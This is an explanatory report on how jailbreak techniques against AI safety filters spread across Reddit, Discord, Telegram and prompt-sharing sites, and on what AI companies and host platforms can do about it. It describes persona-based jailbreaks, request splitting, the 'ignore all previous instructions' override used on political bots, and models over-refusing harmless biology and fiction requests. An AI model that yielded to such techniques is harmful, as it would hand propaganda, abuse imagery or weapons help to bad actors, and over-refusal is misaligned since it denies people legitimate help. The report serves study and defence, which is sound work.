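# How online communities share ways around AI safety filters, and what content moderation can do about it

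## What is an AI safety filter, and who is responsible when people share ways around it?

Generative AI models produce text, images or video on request. The companies that run them forbid some content, such as usable instructions for making weapons, malicious software, and sexual images of real people made without their consent. A safety filter is any measure that stops a model from giving content its maker forbids. The maker trains some measures into the model and places others around it. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had a safety filter from its first day. Within a week, users were looking for ways around it, and many posted what they found. This sharing has since spread across Reddit, Discord, Telegram, 4chan, X, GitHub and websites for swapping prompts, which are the texts that users give to a model.

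A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safety filter should block. The term comes from the earlier practice of unlocking iPhones so that owners could add their own apps, as Metz (2023) noted in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes jailbreaking as "misuse", meaning deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has put on its use. Because this definition depends on the owner's rules, a jailbreak can produce something legal.

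The AI company runs the model and its safety filter, while the host platform runs the site or app where people post and discuss ways around that filter. Their roles are easy to confuse, partly because OpenAI named one of its filters the Moderation API, and "moderation" is also the word for what Reddit does to posts.

### The layers of a safety filter

The first safeguard is training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Developers also write their own jailbreaks and train the model to withstand them. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, while still answering neutral questions asked for factual, historical or educational reasons. The model therefore has to distinguish between requests on the same topic, which is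 much harder to teach than refusing the whole topic.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes fail to do so. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI admitted that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and said it was using its Moderation API to warn about or block some unsafe content. That was an early form of the second layer, which now consists mostly of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model is about to answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company uses them on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to SC Media, the check on Fable 5 has two stages, the first of which screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects possible misuse, the company can block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model.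 It can also add instructions that steer the reply, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

Classifiers run separately from the model, and Anthropic relied on that fact in a public dispute in June 2026. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had got past its safety layer. Anthropic replied that talking a model past its own refusals leaves the classifiers running, SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It also said that some of the published examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. What Pliny claimed to have done could still count as misuse under Vassilev's wording, but Anthropic uses "jailbreak" only for something that gets past the core safeguards and gives real help with high-risk activity. Outsiders can't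 settle the factual dispute because only Anthropic can search its usage records.

The third layer acts on accounts. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the company may then disable the account and any others the same person holds. Users can appeal. OpenAI also publishes escalating penalties for businesses that build products on its models. Repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning email, and if they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the business loses access to the model.

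Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed about 52,000 appeals and won 1,700 of them, roughly 3%. The ban total covers every kind of violation, including use from regions where Anthropic offers no service, so it doesn't show how many of the banned users had tried a jailbreak.

Engineers call stacking safeguards like this "defence in depth". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that each safeguard has holes, but a request has to get through every safeguard.

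### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot why some snake venoms make blood pressure crash, and how that led to a medicine. Scientists isolated toxic components of venom in work that led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) uses captopril's history to show how hard it is to tell good biology from dangerous biology.

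A classifier scores the student's question for risk. The mention of venom may raise the score, and the schoolbook phrasing may lower it. If the score is high enough, the company can hold the answer back while it runs more checks. In OpenAI's version, the user sees text only after the checks pass. The model's training should lead it to explain the effect on the body and leave out anything that resembles a laboratory procedure. The answer goes through another check before the student reads it. The account stays in good standing because one question about venom isn't a pattern of violations.

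Fable 5's response to the student's question would have depended on the month. Anthropic launched the model with a classifier so broad that it sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms noticed the difference most. But toxicology requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm, still go to the weaker model, and the student's question is close to that boundary. A filter's refusal of harmless requests is called over-refusal.

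### Why ordinary language leaves gaps

An AI company can train against the wordings it has seen, and a good classifier will catch many similar ones, but nobody can list every way to phrase a request. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful outputs simply by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, trace the weakness to how developers tune models both to satisfy users and to refuse some of their requests. A jailbreak works by shifting the balance between those two aims.

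Vocabulary is another difficulty, because hardly any word is used only by criminals. In computer security, someone looking for a flaw in a program may want to fix it or to break in, and the request can read the same either way. In its account of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, Anthropic says that for much of this work the difference lies in who is doing it and with what authorization. The text of a request seldom proves who sent it or whether they are authorized.

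Anthropic responds by deliberately setting its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches those requests rather than the dangerous ones. A wider margin is safer but causes more over-refusal. Anthropic still thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It had an obvious interest in that view in June 2026, when it was arguing with the US government over a jailbreak. But Bengio and colleagues, who had no model to defend, also conclude that developers cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful uses.

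### How the sharing began

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates its entry on users bypassing ChatGPT's content filters to 30 November 2022. ChatGPT was released that day, so the date probably means little more than "from the start". A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison is firmer evidence of how quickly people began sharing ways around the filters. *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022), published on 4 December, less than a week after the release, describes a game in which the player tries to get ideas for crimes out of the chatbot. By February 2023, *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) was reporting on a Reddit community whose members worked together to keep a shared technique updated.

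In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, launched a website called Jailbreak Chat. He posted prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums, along with some of his own. Visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Albert told Metz that getting a forbidden answer was like unlocking the next level of a video game. The voting probably mattered more than the collection, because it let newcomers pick a technique that worked without any skill of their own. Yu and colleagues gathered 448 jailbreak prompts from Albert's site and other online sources, and described forums and hobbyists as the front line of jailbreaking.

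To OpenAI, a public collection of jailbreaks was partly a nuisance and partly free testing. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from what they do, but that it warns or suspends users who keep breaking its policies and may ban them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme, which would pay people who report weaknesses.

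### Who can see what, and who can stop it

What Albert's visitors passed around was the technique, the shareable method of getting past a filter. The output is the text, image or video that the model then produces. Yu and colleagues have a neat notation for the difference. Call the user's forbidden question *q* and the jailbreak prompt *p*. The model refuses *q* alone and answers *p* + *q*. People trade *p*, while each user supplies a *q* of their own, and the range of those is wide. Albert used jailbreaks to get directions for building weapons, and also to get imitations of Hemingway that he thought were closer to the original. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament. (It picked the wrong team.)

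A post that shares a technique may contain nothing anyone would call harmful, and the resulting output may show no sign of the technique. So a rule against one doesn't automatically cover the other. Four separate events occur between the first post and the final harm, and no company is well placed to address all of them.

| Event | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts a technique | The host platform and its users; the AI company, if its staff go looking | The host platform, by removing the post or the account |
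| Someone tries the technique on a company's model | The AI company | The AI company, through trained refusal, a classifier or a ban |
| The model produces an output | The user and the AI company | The AI company, if a classifier catches the answer before delivery |
| Someone shares the output | The host platform and its users; the AI company only by chance or by report | The host platform, by removing the post or the account |

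A Reddit moderator who reads a post sharing a jailbreak cannot tell how many people went on to try it, and can only find out whether it works by trying it. The AI company may have a record of every attempt. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to research jailbreaks. But an AI company cannot delete anything from Reddit. If it bans the person who posted the jailbreak, that person loses access to the model, but the post stays up.

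AI companies do monitor platforms they don't run. Anthropic, for example, watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of misuse. Its draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks gives its highest "discoverability" score to any technique that is already public, and its lowest to one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential. If a host platform leaves a technique up, the AI company may therefore rate it as more dangerous. The AI company's remedy is a patch, a change that stops the known technique from working.

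One firm can hold both roles. Some features of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, fall under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers duties that host platforms also have, such as handling reports from users.

In June 2026, the US government directed its response to a jailbreak at the AI company, Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Anthropic's model Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filter, and the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationalities, so it shut off access for everyone. It objected that weaker models could find the same flaws. The controls lasted until 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary had confirmed their removal. The technique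 came from a research report rather than a forum, so the case doesn't show how officials would treat a platform that hosted a jailbreak.

### When no company stands in between

All of this assumes that the model runs on its maker's computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The download includes the trained refusals, which a user with some skill can train out, but not the classifiers on the company's servers or the account bans. For these models, the two middle rows of the table would therefore list only the user, not the AI company.

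Release is also permanent. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, can take down versions modified for harm, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find another copy. The most durable measure is to remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns the subject well. According to figures Bengio and colleagues cite, this can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

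In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best of these open models were less than a year behind the leading closed models. They say only that it is unclear who should be responsible for the harm when a stranger modifies an open model.

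## Who shares these techniques, and what do they want?

Many people who try to get past safety filters are ordinary users with everyday reasons. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) measured how common such attempts are among regular chatbot users, which earlier studies of jailbreaking had not done. They surveyed adults in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer research questionnaires.

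### What ordinary users report

Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 people who closely matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. The researchers dropped people who rushed or failed a quality check, which left a final sample of 906 weekly users. Few of them would have called themselves jailbreakers, so the researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway. In all, 231 people had tried.

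Grosse and Ebert report this share as a quarter in one place and 28% in another because they divide by different totals. The 28% figure is based on the 834 people counted in the answers about refusals, rather than on 906.

| Group | Tried to get past a refusal | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users in the sample | 231 of 906 | 25% |
| Users counted in the question on refusals | 231 of 834 | 28% |
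| Users who had met a refusal | 231 of 351 | 66% |
| Men | 168 of 520 | 32% |
| Women | 60 of 380 | 16% |

Most people in the survey had never had a chatbot refuse them, but 66% of those who had been refused tried again. If the weekly users who dropped out behaved like those who stayed, roughly 9% of UK adults had tried to get past a refusal by mid-2024.

Men had tried jailbreaking at twice the rate of women, a wider gap than the "slightly more" in the paper's summary. The newest and the longest-standing users tried more often than those in between. People who rated their own knowledge of chatbots highly also tried more often. None of these traits predicted jailbreaking in a regression that included them together, so they describe this sample and may not explain much.

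Grosse and Ebert offered three motives, and people could choose more than one. Exploring the chatbot's limits drew 129 answers, entertainment 121 and seeking specific information 120. The paper gives these as 13% or 14% of all 906 users, but each is just over half of the people who had tried. It also says that 191 people had a single motive, which cannot be right, because 65 more had two and 38 had all three, and the total would then exceed 231. The other counts imply that 126 people had one motive. (The 191 seems to include the 65 who had two.)

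Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with the chatbot's help and needed a gory scene, and the other was sure the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Both seem to have been dealing with over-refusal.

These results are self-reported. Nobody checked whether the attempts worked, and people may have forgotten or concealed some. The three motives listed were all respectable, so someone who wanted help with a crime could have ticked "specific information". The definition is so broad that a person who rephrased a refused question once counts the same as someone who pasted in a well-known jailbreak. Because the questions covered only refusals, attempts and reasons, the results don't show how many people took a technique from a forum or posted one.

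### Hobbyists and professional testers

Interviews give a better picture of the people who post. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the most active people in public discussions and asked each one for more names. The group included research scientists, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and a person who handled inventory at a weed farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers had approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to talk.

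Many of the 28 said they did it mainly out of curiosity or for fun, like the hobbyists who told Metz that jailbreaking resembled a video game. Some also hoped to make the models safer. They had no settled name for the activity. Only two called it jailbreaking, and four preferred "red teaming", a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses on one's own side. Others talked about prompts as spells and models as demons, which explains the study's title.

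The people sharing these techniques were also careful to credit others. One participant, who had gathered many examples in a blog post, insisted that most of them were other people's work. Such collections inspired further attempts, and AI companies used them too because they urgently needed people who could find weaknesses in their models.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but their method made that result likely. They studied people who shared their work openly, and they include the absence of malice in their definition of red teaming. They also concede that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. The study provides good evidence about the early, public part of the scene but little about people who preferred to stay hidden.

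Some hobbyist communities have since grown large. David McCarthy, a jailbreaker whom the Guardian profiled in April 2026, runs a Discord server with almost 9,000 members. The server associated with Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who claimed to have got past Fable 5's safety layer, is larger. Pliny started it in May 2023 so that jailbreakers could pool their efforts, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Published figures for its size range from over 20,000 members to the 40,000 in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast interview from December 2025. Discord membership includes people who joined once and never returned, so neither figure measures how many people take part.

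Pliny is an enthusiast who also criticizes filters. The Latent Space notes present jailbreaking as "liberation" and filters as "security theater" that makes models less capable without making anyone safer. On this view, locking down a company's model is futile because open-weight models are close behind, and real safety work belongs in the wider system around the model and in the physical world. The gap is short, as the *International AI Safety Report* estimated, but even a few months' delay can be useful, and many people who would paste a prompt into a chatbot would never set up their own model.

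Pliny also argues for openness. After a dispute over software bugs, the judging and whether Anthropic would publish the data, Pliny sat out the company's $30,000 challenge to break its safeguards. BT6, a group of 28 hackers that Pliny leads, turns down work if it can't release the data. Latent Space credits Pliny with predicting how attackers would use Claude in real intrusions, 11 months before Anthropic disclosed such a case. If that's right, the prediction gave defenders a useful warning, though attackers could read it too.

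OpenAI once banned Pliny from its models and later reinstated the account.

Professional testers such as Valen Tagliabue, whom the Guardian also profiled, disclose their findings privately, which gives the AI company time to prepare a patch before the technique circulates. But outsiders then can't check how serious the weakness was or whether the company fixed it, which is much of what Pliny objects to. The same person can have the skills for both roles, which often differ mainly in who gets to read the findings.

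### People who want the harmful output

Some users want a jailbreak only for the output it produces. The far right is a well-documented example. Molas and Lopes (2024), in *Say it's only fictional*, followed dozens of far-right groups and threads on Reddit, 4chan, X and Telegram for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague. They searched for "AI" and "Artificial Intelligence" and collected more than 100 posts from late 2023 to the summer of 2024, along with 7,082 replies, 5,552 photos and 816 videos. They sorted the material by hand, because automatic tools are poor at telling irony from sincerity, and kept 337 relevant messages, comments and images.

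These users wanted propaganda, including racist and antisemitic pictures, songs and videos, that looked innocent enough to stay online. Often someone asked the group which tool to use or how to get around a refusal. Others suggested wordings, tried them and reported back. Even a ban could help the group, since the banned user could explain what had triggered it, how long it lasted and which other tools were less strict. Some users made their content with a less restricted tool and then returned to a mainstream platform to spread it.

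They feared bans by AI companies as well as removals by host platforms, so some told others to share prompts by private message rather than in public. Microsoft's Bing image generator was popular with them, and some suspected that the company could trace its images across the web, so they altered the files before posting.

The filters did hinder these users. Users complained that older techniques had stopped working, and one offered a workaround that needed five to ten tries. Another guessed that Bing had banned almost everyone in the thread. These complaints are anecdotal, but they count against Pliny's view that filters do nothing for safety.

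Molas and Lopes show that this behaviour exists, but not how common it is, because they searched only for posts about AI and didn't count how often each kind of exchange occurred. They also class some ordinary questions as "jailbreaking", such as which tool accepts song lyrics of more than 3,000 characters. They conclude that the community is successfully bringing radicalising material into the mainstream, but they didn't measure how many people saw the material or whether it changed anyone's mind. Their suggestion that AI companies require identification or payment also rests on thin evidence, including a user's advice to save images in case free access ended.

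In some of these groups, buyers paid for the models' output. Prices ranged from $2 for a post to $25 for five minutes' work. Molas and Lopes calculate that a seller could earn $2,400 in an eight-hour day, but this is a maximum rather than an estimate of actual earnings, because it assumes a customer paying the top price every five minutes. Sellers in criminal markets may instead charge for the technique, or for access to a model on which it already works, and they have a commercial reason to keep the details from anyone who hasn't paid.

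Other users want sexual images of real women who never agreed to them. Members of one Telegram group targeted Grok, xAI's chatbot, for this purpose. Such non-consensual intimate imagery harms the woman regardless of the maker's motive. Someone who made it for fun could truthfully have chosen "entertainment" in Grosse and Ebert's survey.

### Civic resistance or coercive control?

Two papers from 2026 present jailbreaking in nearly opposite ways. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, March 2026) presents it as a peaceful way for citizens to resist political bots, which are automated accounts that push a political message. A user who suspects that an account is a bot tells it to drop its instructions and do something silly, such as provide a cupcake recipe. If the account complies, everyone reading the thread can see that it is probably automated.

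Day and colleagues argue that exposing a bot account works by changing how people interpret its posts. Many similar messages create an impression of consensus, and hostile ones suggest that a real group of people means harm. Exposure weakens both impressions without deleting anything. If the suspected bot turns out to be human, they say, the only result is a confused reply.

The idea is appealing but has little evidence behind it so far. The paper's example is a widely shared but unverified screenshot, and Day and colleagues offer no data on how often the method works or whether it calms a conflict. They admit that a better-defended bot could ignore the request and so seem more human. A person could also post a recipe as a joke. The trick also isn't a jailbreak in the sense of getting blocked content, because no safety filter forbids cupcake recipes. The user is instead overriding the instructions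 of whoever runs the bot.

In the November paper, *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) closely read one popular jailbreak that gives a model an invented identity, and compared it with research on coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships. They found the same tactics in both. The jailbreak presents refusal as a betrayal of the user, and the user's disapproval as a threat to the model's existence. They think this works because training on human ratings teaches models to seek approval. If so, training models to be more attentive to users would strengthen the tendency that the jailbreak exploits.

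They also reject the description of jailbreaking as liberation. They argue that unlocking an iPhone gives its owner access to what was already there, whereas this kind of jailbreak imposes a new, obedient identity on the model. This is a good objection to the idea that jailbreakers free a "true" model from its filter, but it doesn't address Pliny's separate arguments about openness and open-weight models.

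Ackles and Whitson make no claim about the intentions or morals of people who use such jailbreaks, and their argument doesn't depend on whether a model can suffer. Their evidence is a single text, so it can't show how widespread the pattern is. The earlier interviews by Inie and colleagues offer a rough check. Their participants' most common metaphor pictured the model as a fortress with walls to get around. Only a few people spoke of forcing or subjugating it, and one of them later asked the researchers to keep that remark anonymous.

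The two papers mostly cover different situations, one a public reply to a suspicious account and the other a long text that someone pastes into a private chat. Both can be right about their own case, but neither supports a general conclusion about jailbreakers.

### Why mixed motives matter

Everyone described here can use a technique that is posted publicly. Suppose a hobbyist finds a way to make a chatbot write violent scenes and posts it on a forum to show that the filter is clumsy. A novelist could use it to finish a chapter, and a professional tester could report it to the AI company. A far-right user could use it to write propaganda, and a seller could repackage it for people who don't read the forum. The hobbyist may not have wanted any of this and may never hear about it.

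These groups also meet in the same places. Molas and Lopes found discussions of far-right content in AI groups and of AI in far-right groups. The person who answers a newcomer's question in a general AI group may not know what the newcomer plans to make.

Grosse and Ebert warn that playful attempts may be hard to tell from real attacks, even for an AI company that can see the requests. A host platform's moderators usually have only the post and whatever reason its writer gives. If they judge by that reason, they will leave up techniques that other readers use for abuse, but judging each post by its worst possible use would also remove much of what hobbyists and researchers publish.

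## How does a technique spread from one person to many?

A technique starts with one person who notices that a model has answered something it normally refuses. That person can keep quiet, tell the AI company or post the discovery, and telling the company is often harder than posting. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, an AI Frontiers article, says that people outside a company's bounty programme have no safe way to report a jailbreak that gives help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It says some researchers won't join a programme that would silence them permanently, and companies often provide no clear route to the team that could fix the problem. It was written by people who look for jailbreaks themselves and had to go through personal contacts to report them. They have a stake in better terms, and their complaint is mainly about the most dangerous discoveries.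 A hobbyist with a milder jailbreak can post it on Reddit in a minute and have an audience the same day.

Most of the quantitative data on the next stages comes from one project, JailbreakHub. For *Do Anything Now* (2023, final version 2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected prompts that people had shared online during ChatGPT's first year and tracked them from site to site. It was the first systematic study of jailbreaks that ordinary users share, as opposed to ones that researchers devise in a laboratory.

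### How JailbreakHub gathered its prompts

Shen and colleagues chose three Reddit forums where people often posted about ChatGPT. The largest had 2.3 million members, and the smallest, with 13,500, existed for sharing jailbreaks. People join Discord servers by invitation link, so the researchers searched a public directory for servers associated with "ChatGPT" and inspected the 20 with the most members. Six had channels for collecting prompts. The researchers added three prompt-sharing websites, including Albert's Jailbreak Chat, and two existing datasets.

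The researchers relied mostly on users' own labels to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. They counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged it as one, or if it appeared on Jailbreak Chat or in the jailbreak forum. Software pulled out prompts that followed a site's standard format, and two of the researchers reviewed the results.

| Platform | Sources | Prompts collected | Jailbreaks |
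|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

Jailbreaks made up 9.3% of the total. The researchers kept only jailbreaks from the largest Reddit forum, while the websites supplied thousands of ordinary prompts. The percentage therefore reflects how they collected the material and doesn't measure the share of all prompts on the internet that are jailbreaks.

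To check the labels, three people separately sorted 400 randomly chosen prompts, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly (a score of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). So people can recognise a jailbreak, at least among prompts from 2023. The score doesn't measure how often the three agreed with the labels.

### Testing, selecting and revising

Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those did so only once. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that most contributors were amateurs whose prompts might not work. Readers tested the prompts and often discussed in the comments whether they worked, and visitors to Jailbreak Chat voted on the same question.

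To see which techniques caught on, the researchers compared the prompts' wording by counting how many single-character changes it would take to turn one prompt into another. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, then used an algorithm to find 131 densely linked groups. The paper calls these "communities", but they are clusters of similar prompts rather than groups of people.

About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. In these small clusters, an average of two accounts shared the prompts on two sources over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days in the larger clusters. Shen and colleagues suggest that users share and adapt the prompts that work, while the others soon disappear.

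That is plausible, but their own tests only partly support it, because prompts from the small clusters worked almost as often on average as those from the large ones. Being early or easy to find may have helped a technique as much as being effective. Because prompts were compared by their characters, someone who kept the idea of a jailbreak but rewrote it from scratch, or translated it, would have started a new cluster. Ideas may have lasted longer and spread further than the clusters suggest.

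The earliest and most widely spread cluster of prompts, which the researchers named "Basic", gave the chatbot an invented character. Its first prompt appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Nobody in the sample shared it after October, possibly because OpenAI had patched it, but by then users had long been building on it. Another cluster, "Advanced", combined several kinds of deception, and its prompts were more than twice as long as those in "Basic".

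The average jailbreak was 555 tokens (word fragments) long, 50% longer than an ordinary prompt. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released models with stronger safety features. Users seem to have kept adding text to get past each new version, although longer prompts didn't succeed significantly more often.

Longer prompts are not necessarily cleverer. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined more than two million real conversations, some from dedicated jailbreaking communities. Using measures such as variety of vocabulary and how far the text could be compressed, they found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than other conversations. A newcomer who copies a prompt and changes a few lines is writing in much the same way as everyone else.

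A few people did far more of this work than the rest. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that kept sharing and improving jailbreaks for over 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. These accounts were 3.5% of those that shared any jailbreaks, but they contributed about 250 prompts, perhaps a sixth or more of the whole collection. The most active, a Discord account, posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days. Its owner also discussed strategy with others and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to the newer GPT-4 and to Google's Bard.

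### From forums to collections

Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and last on websites that collect them, 23 days later on average. These sites save visitors from reading through old threads. In 2023 some also offered a model to run the prompt on, so visitors didn't have to copy anything. Shen and colleagues think this turned forums into places to promote jailbreaks that people used elsewhere.

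From December 2022 to August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks in the sample each month. From September, prompt-collection websites supplied more than 75%. The researchers describe this as a move from online communities to those websites.

The evidence for an apparent move to prompt-sharing websites comes almost entirely from one site, FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues' data from the other two websites end in May and June 2023, so every website jailbreak from September onwards came from FlowGPT. Three of the six Discord servers also stopped yielding prompts by the end of September. The rise at FlowGPT was real, and two of the larger clusters of jailbreak prompts appeared nowhere else, so by then people were publishing new techniques there as well as copying old ones. But if users left the sampled servers for others, their prompts were no longer counted, and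 FlowGPT's share would have risen even if nobody had moved there. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT's security team, which began an investigation.

Collecting also makes a technique harder to remove, since a copy can outlast the original post. Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, but its 79 prompts remain in the JailbreakHub dataset, which the researchers promised to release and update twice a year. People who build safety filters need realistic jailbreaks to test them on, but compiling these datasets makes academics collectors too. A moderator who deleted a prompt from Reddit could not remove the copy in a research archive.

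### What public posts leave out

Everything in JailbreakHub came from places an outsider could find. Shen and colleagues could join a Discord server only if its owner had listed it in the directory, and they looked only at the larger ones. They collected nothing from Telegram, 4chan or private messages. A technique that a dozen friends kept among themselves would not appear in the data.

The "Anarchy" cluster of prompts began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the discussion around it, the researchers found users asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The far-right users whom Molas and Lopes observed gave each other the same advice. The researchers could measure the delays for "Anarchy" only because someone eventually ignored the request, so the study's delays exclude any prompts that stayed secret.

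The worst cases may never appear on a public forum. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI cited Cambridge researchers who had found the jihadist group Boko Haram using language models to work on explosives. The group reportedly trained its cells to jailbreak the models. This account is second-hand, but a count of Reddit posts would miss that kind of teaching.

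JailbreakHub also counted people who posted but could not count readers. In the Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks, the prompts in the sample came from 183 accounts, a little over 1% of its members.

### Different platforms for different jobs

By 2026, jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into one with "its own division of labor" across platforms, according to Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at Open Measures. The company, which sells tools for monitoring online platforms, had studied where jailbreakers and other attackers gather. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Aliapoulios explained that people discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell on Telegram.

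He added that people use X for promotion, with posts that link to the Discord servers where the work happens. He cautioned that this was "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

The published account gives no numbers for the other platforms either. It omits how many posts or channels Open Measures examined, how it chose them, and how often it saw the same technique move from 4chan to Discord to Telegram. IT Brew also mixes the trade in jailbreaks with the trade in stolen data. Its example of a sale on Telegram, which came from a different security firm, involved data stolen from a company, and the story includes no example of anyone selling a jailbreak.

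Other material from the firm fits the description but does not supply the missing evidence. Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* calls Telegram a primary marketplace for cybercriminals and says they stayed there despite a surge of enforcement after its founder, Pavel Durov, was arrested in 2024. The only increase it reports is a fourfold rise in activity involving brokers of stolen accounts from 2025 to 2026. The page recommends that security teams monitor six platforms, all of which the company's product covers.

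Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users who teach each other to make sexual images with AI in private as the legal risks of sharing them grow. Many of these users run a model themselves, so there may be no company filter to get past. Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, found people on Reddit, 4chan and Discord exchanging skills for building chatbot characters and avoiding the models' filters. The presence of the same kind of exchange on all three suggests that the platforms' roles overlap.

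Open Measures and JailbreakHub covered mostly different sites, so comparing their maps can't show that jailbreakers left Reddit for 4chan and Telegram. Discord is the only site on which both reported in any detail, and their findings there agree. Shen and colleagues found their most persistent contributor on Discord, and accounts there shared slightly more jailbreaks each than ordinary prompts. Neither project set out to test whether bans pushed people from one platform to another.

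### Selling techniques, or the promise of them

Anyone can try a technique that is shared for free and complain in the comments if it fails. Buyers can't test a secret technique before paying for it, which makes fraud easy. It also makes the criminal market hard for researchers to assess, and most of what they know about that market comes from companies that sell protection against it.

The best independent evidence is from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of underground forums and found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read about 3,200 closely. Sellers advertised "Dark AI", usually a jailbroken model under a new name, on most major forums until late 2024.

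Interest in these products was high, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully, either to learn or to build tools. Users mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or reported that the tools couldn't write working code without expert help. Some were simply excited that a chatbot would discuss crime, though it did so in very general terms. The researchers also found encouraging signs that AI companies' filters were holding back new kinds of harm.

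Thread counts were also modest. None of the 11 AI-related topics ever drew more than 100 new threads in a month, and fewer than 25 at any time mentioned the best-known jailbroken product. However, the software missed many threads, failing to assign 44% to any topic in a test on forum sections entirely about AI.

Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. That warning applies to nearly everything published about the market in 2026. The companies could still be right, particularly because the Cambridge data stop in December 2025 and models have since become much better at hacking.

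The companies mostly agree that the trade is active. ThreatDown (2026) describes a "thriving marketplace" built on jailbroken access to leading models and on open-weight models without their safeguards. Experts in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said hackers regularly compare models and trade jailbreak techniques on forums. One expert, from the security firm Halcyon, said underground markets sell jailbroken versions of the leading models.

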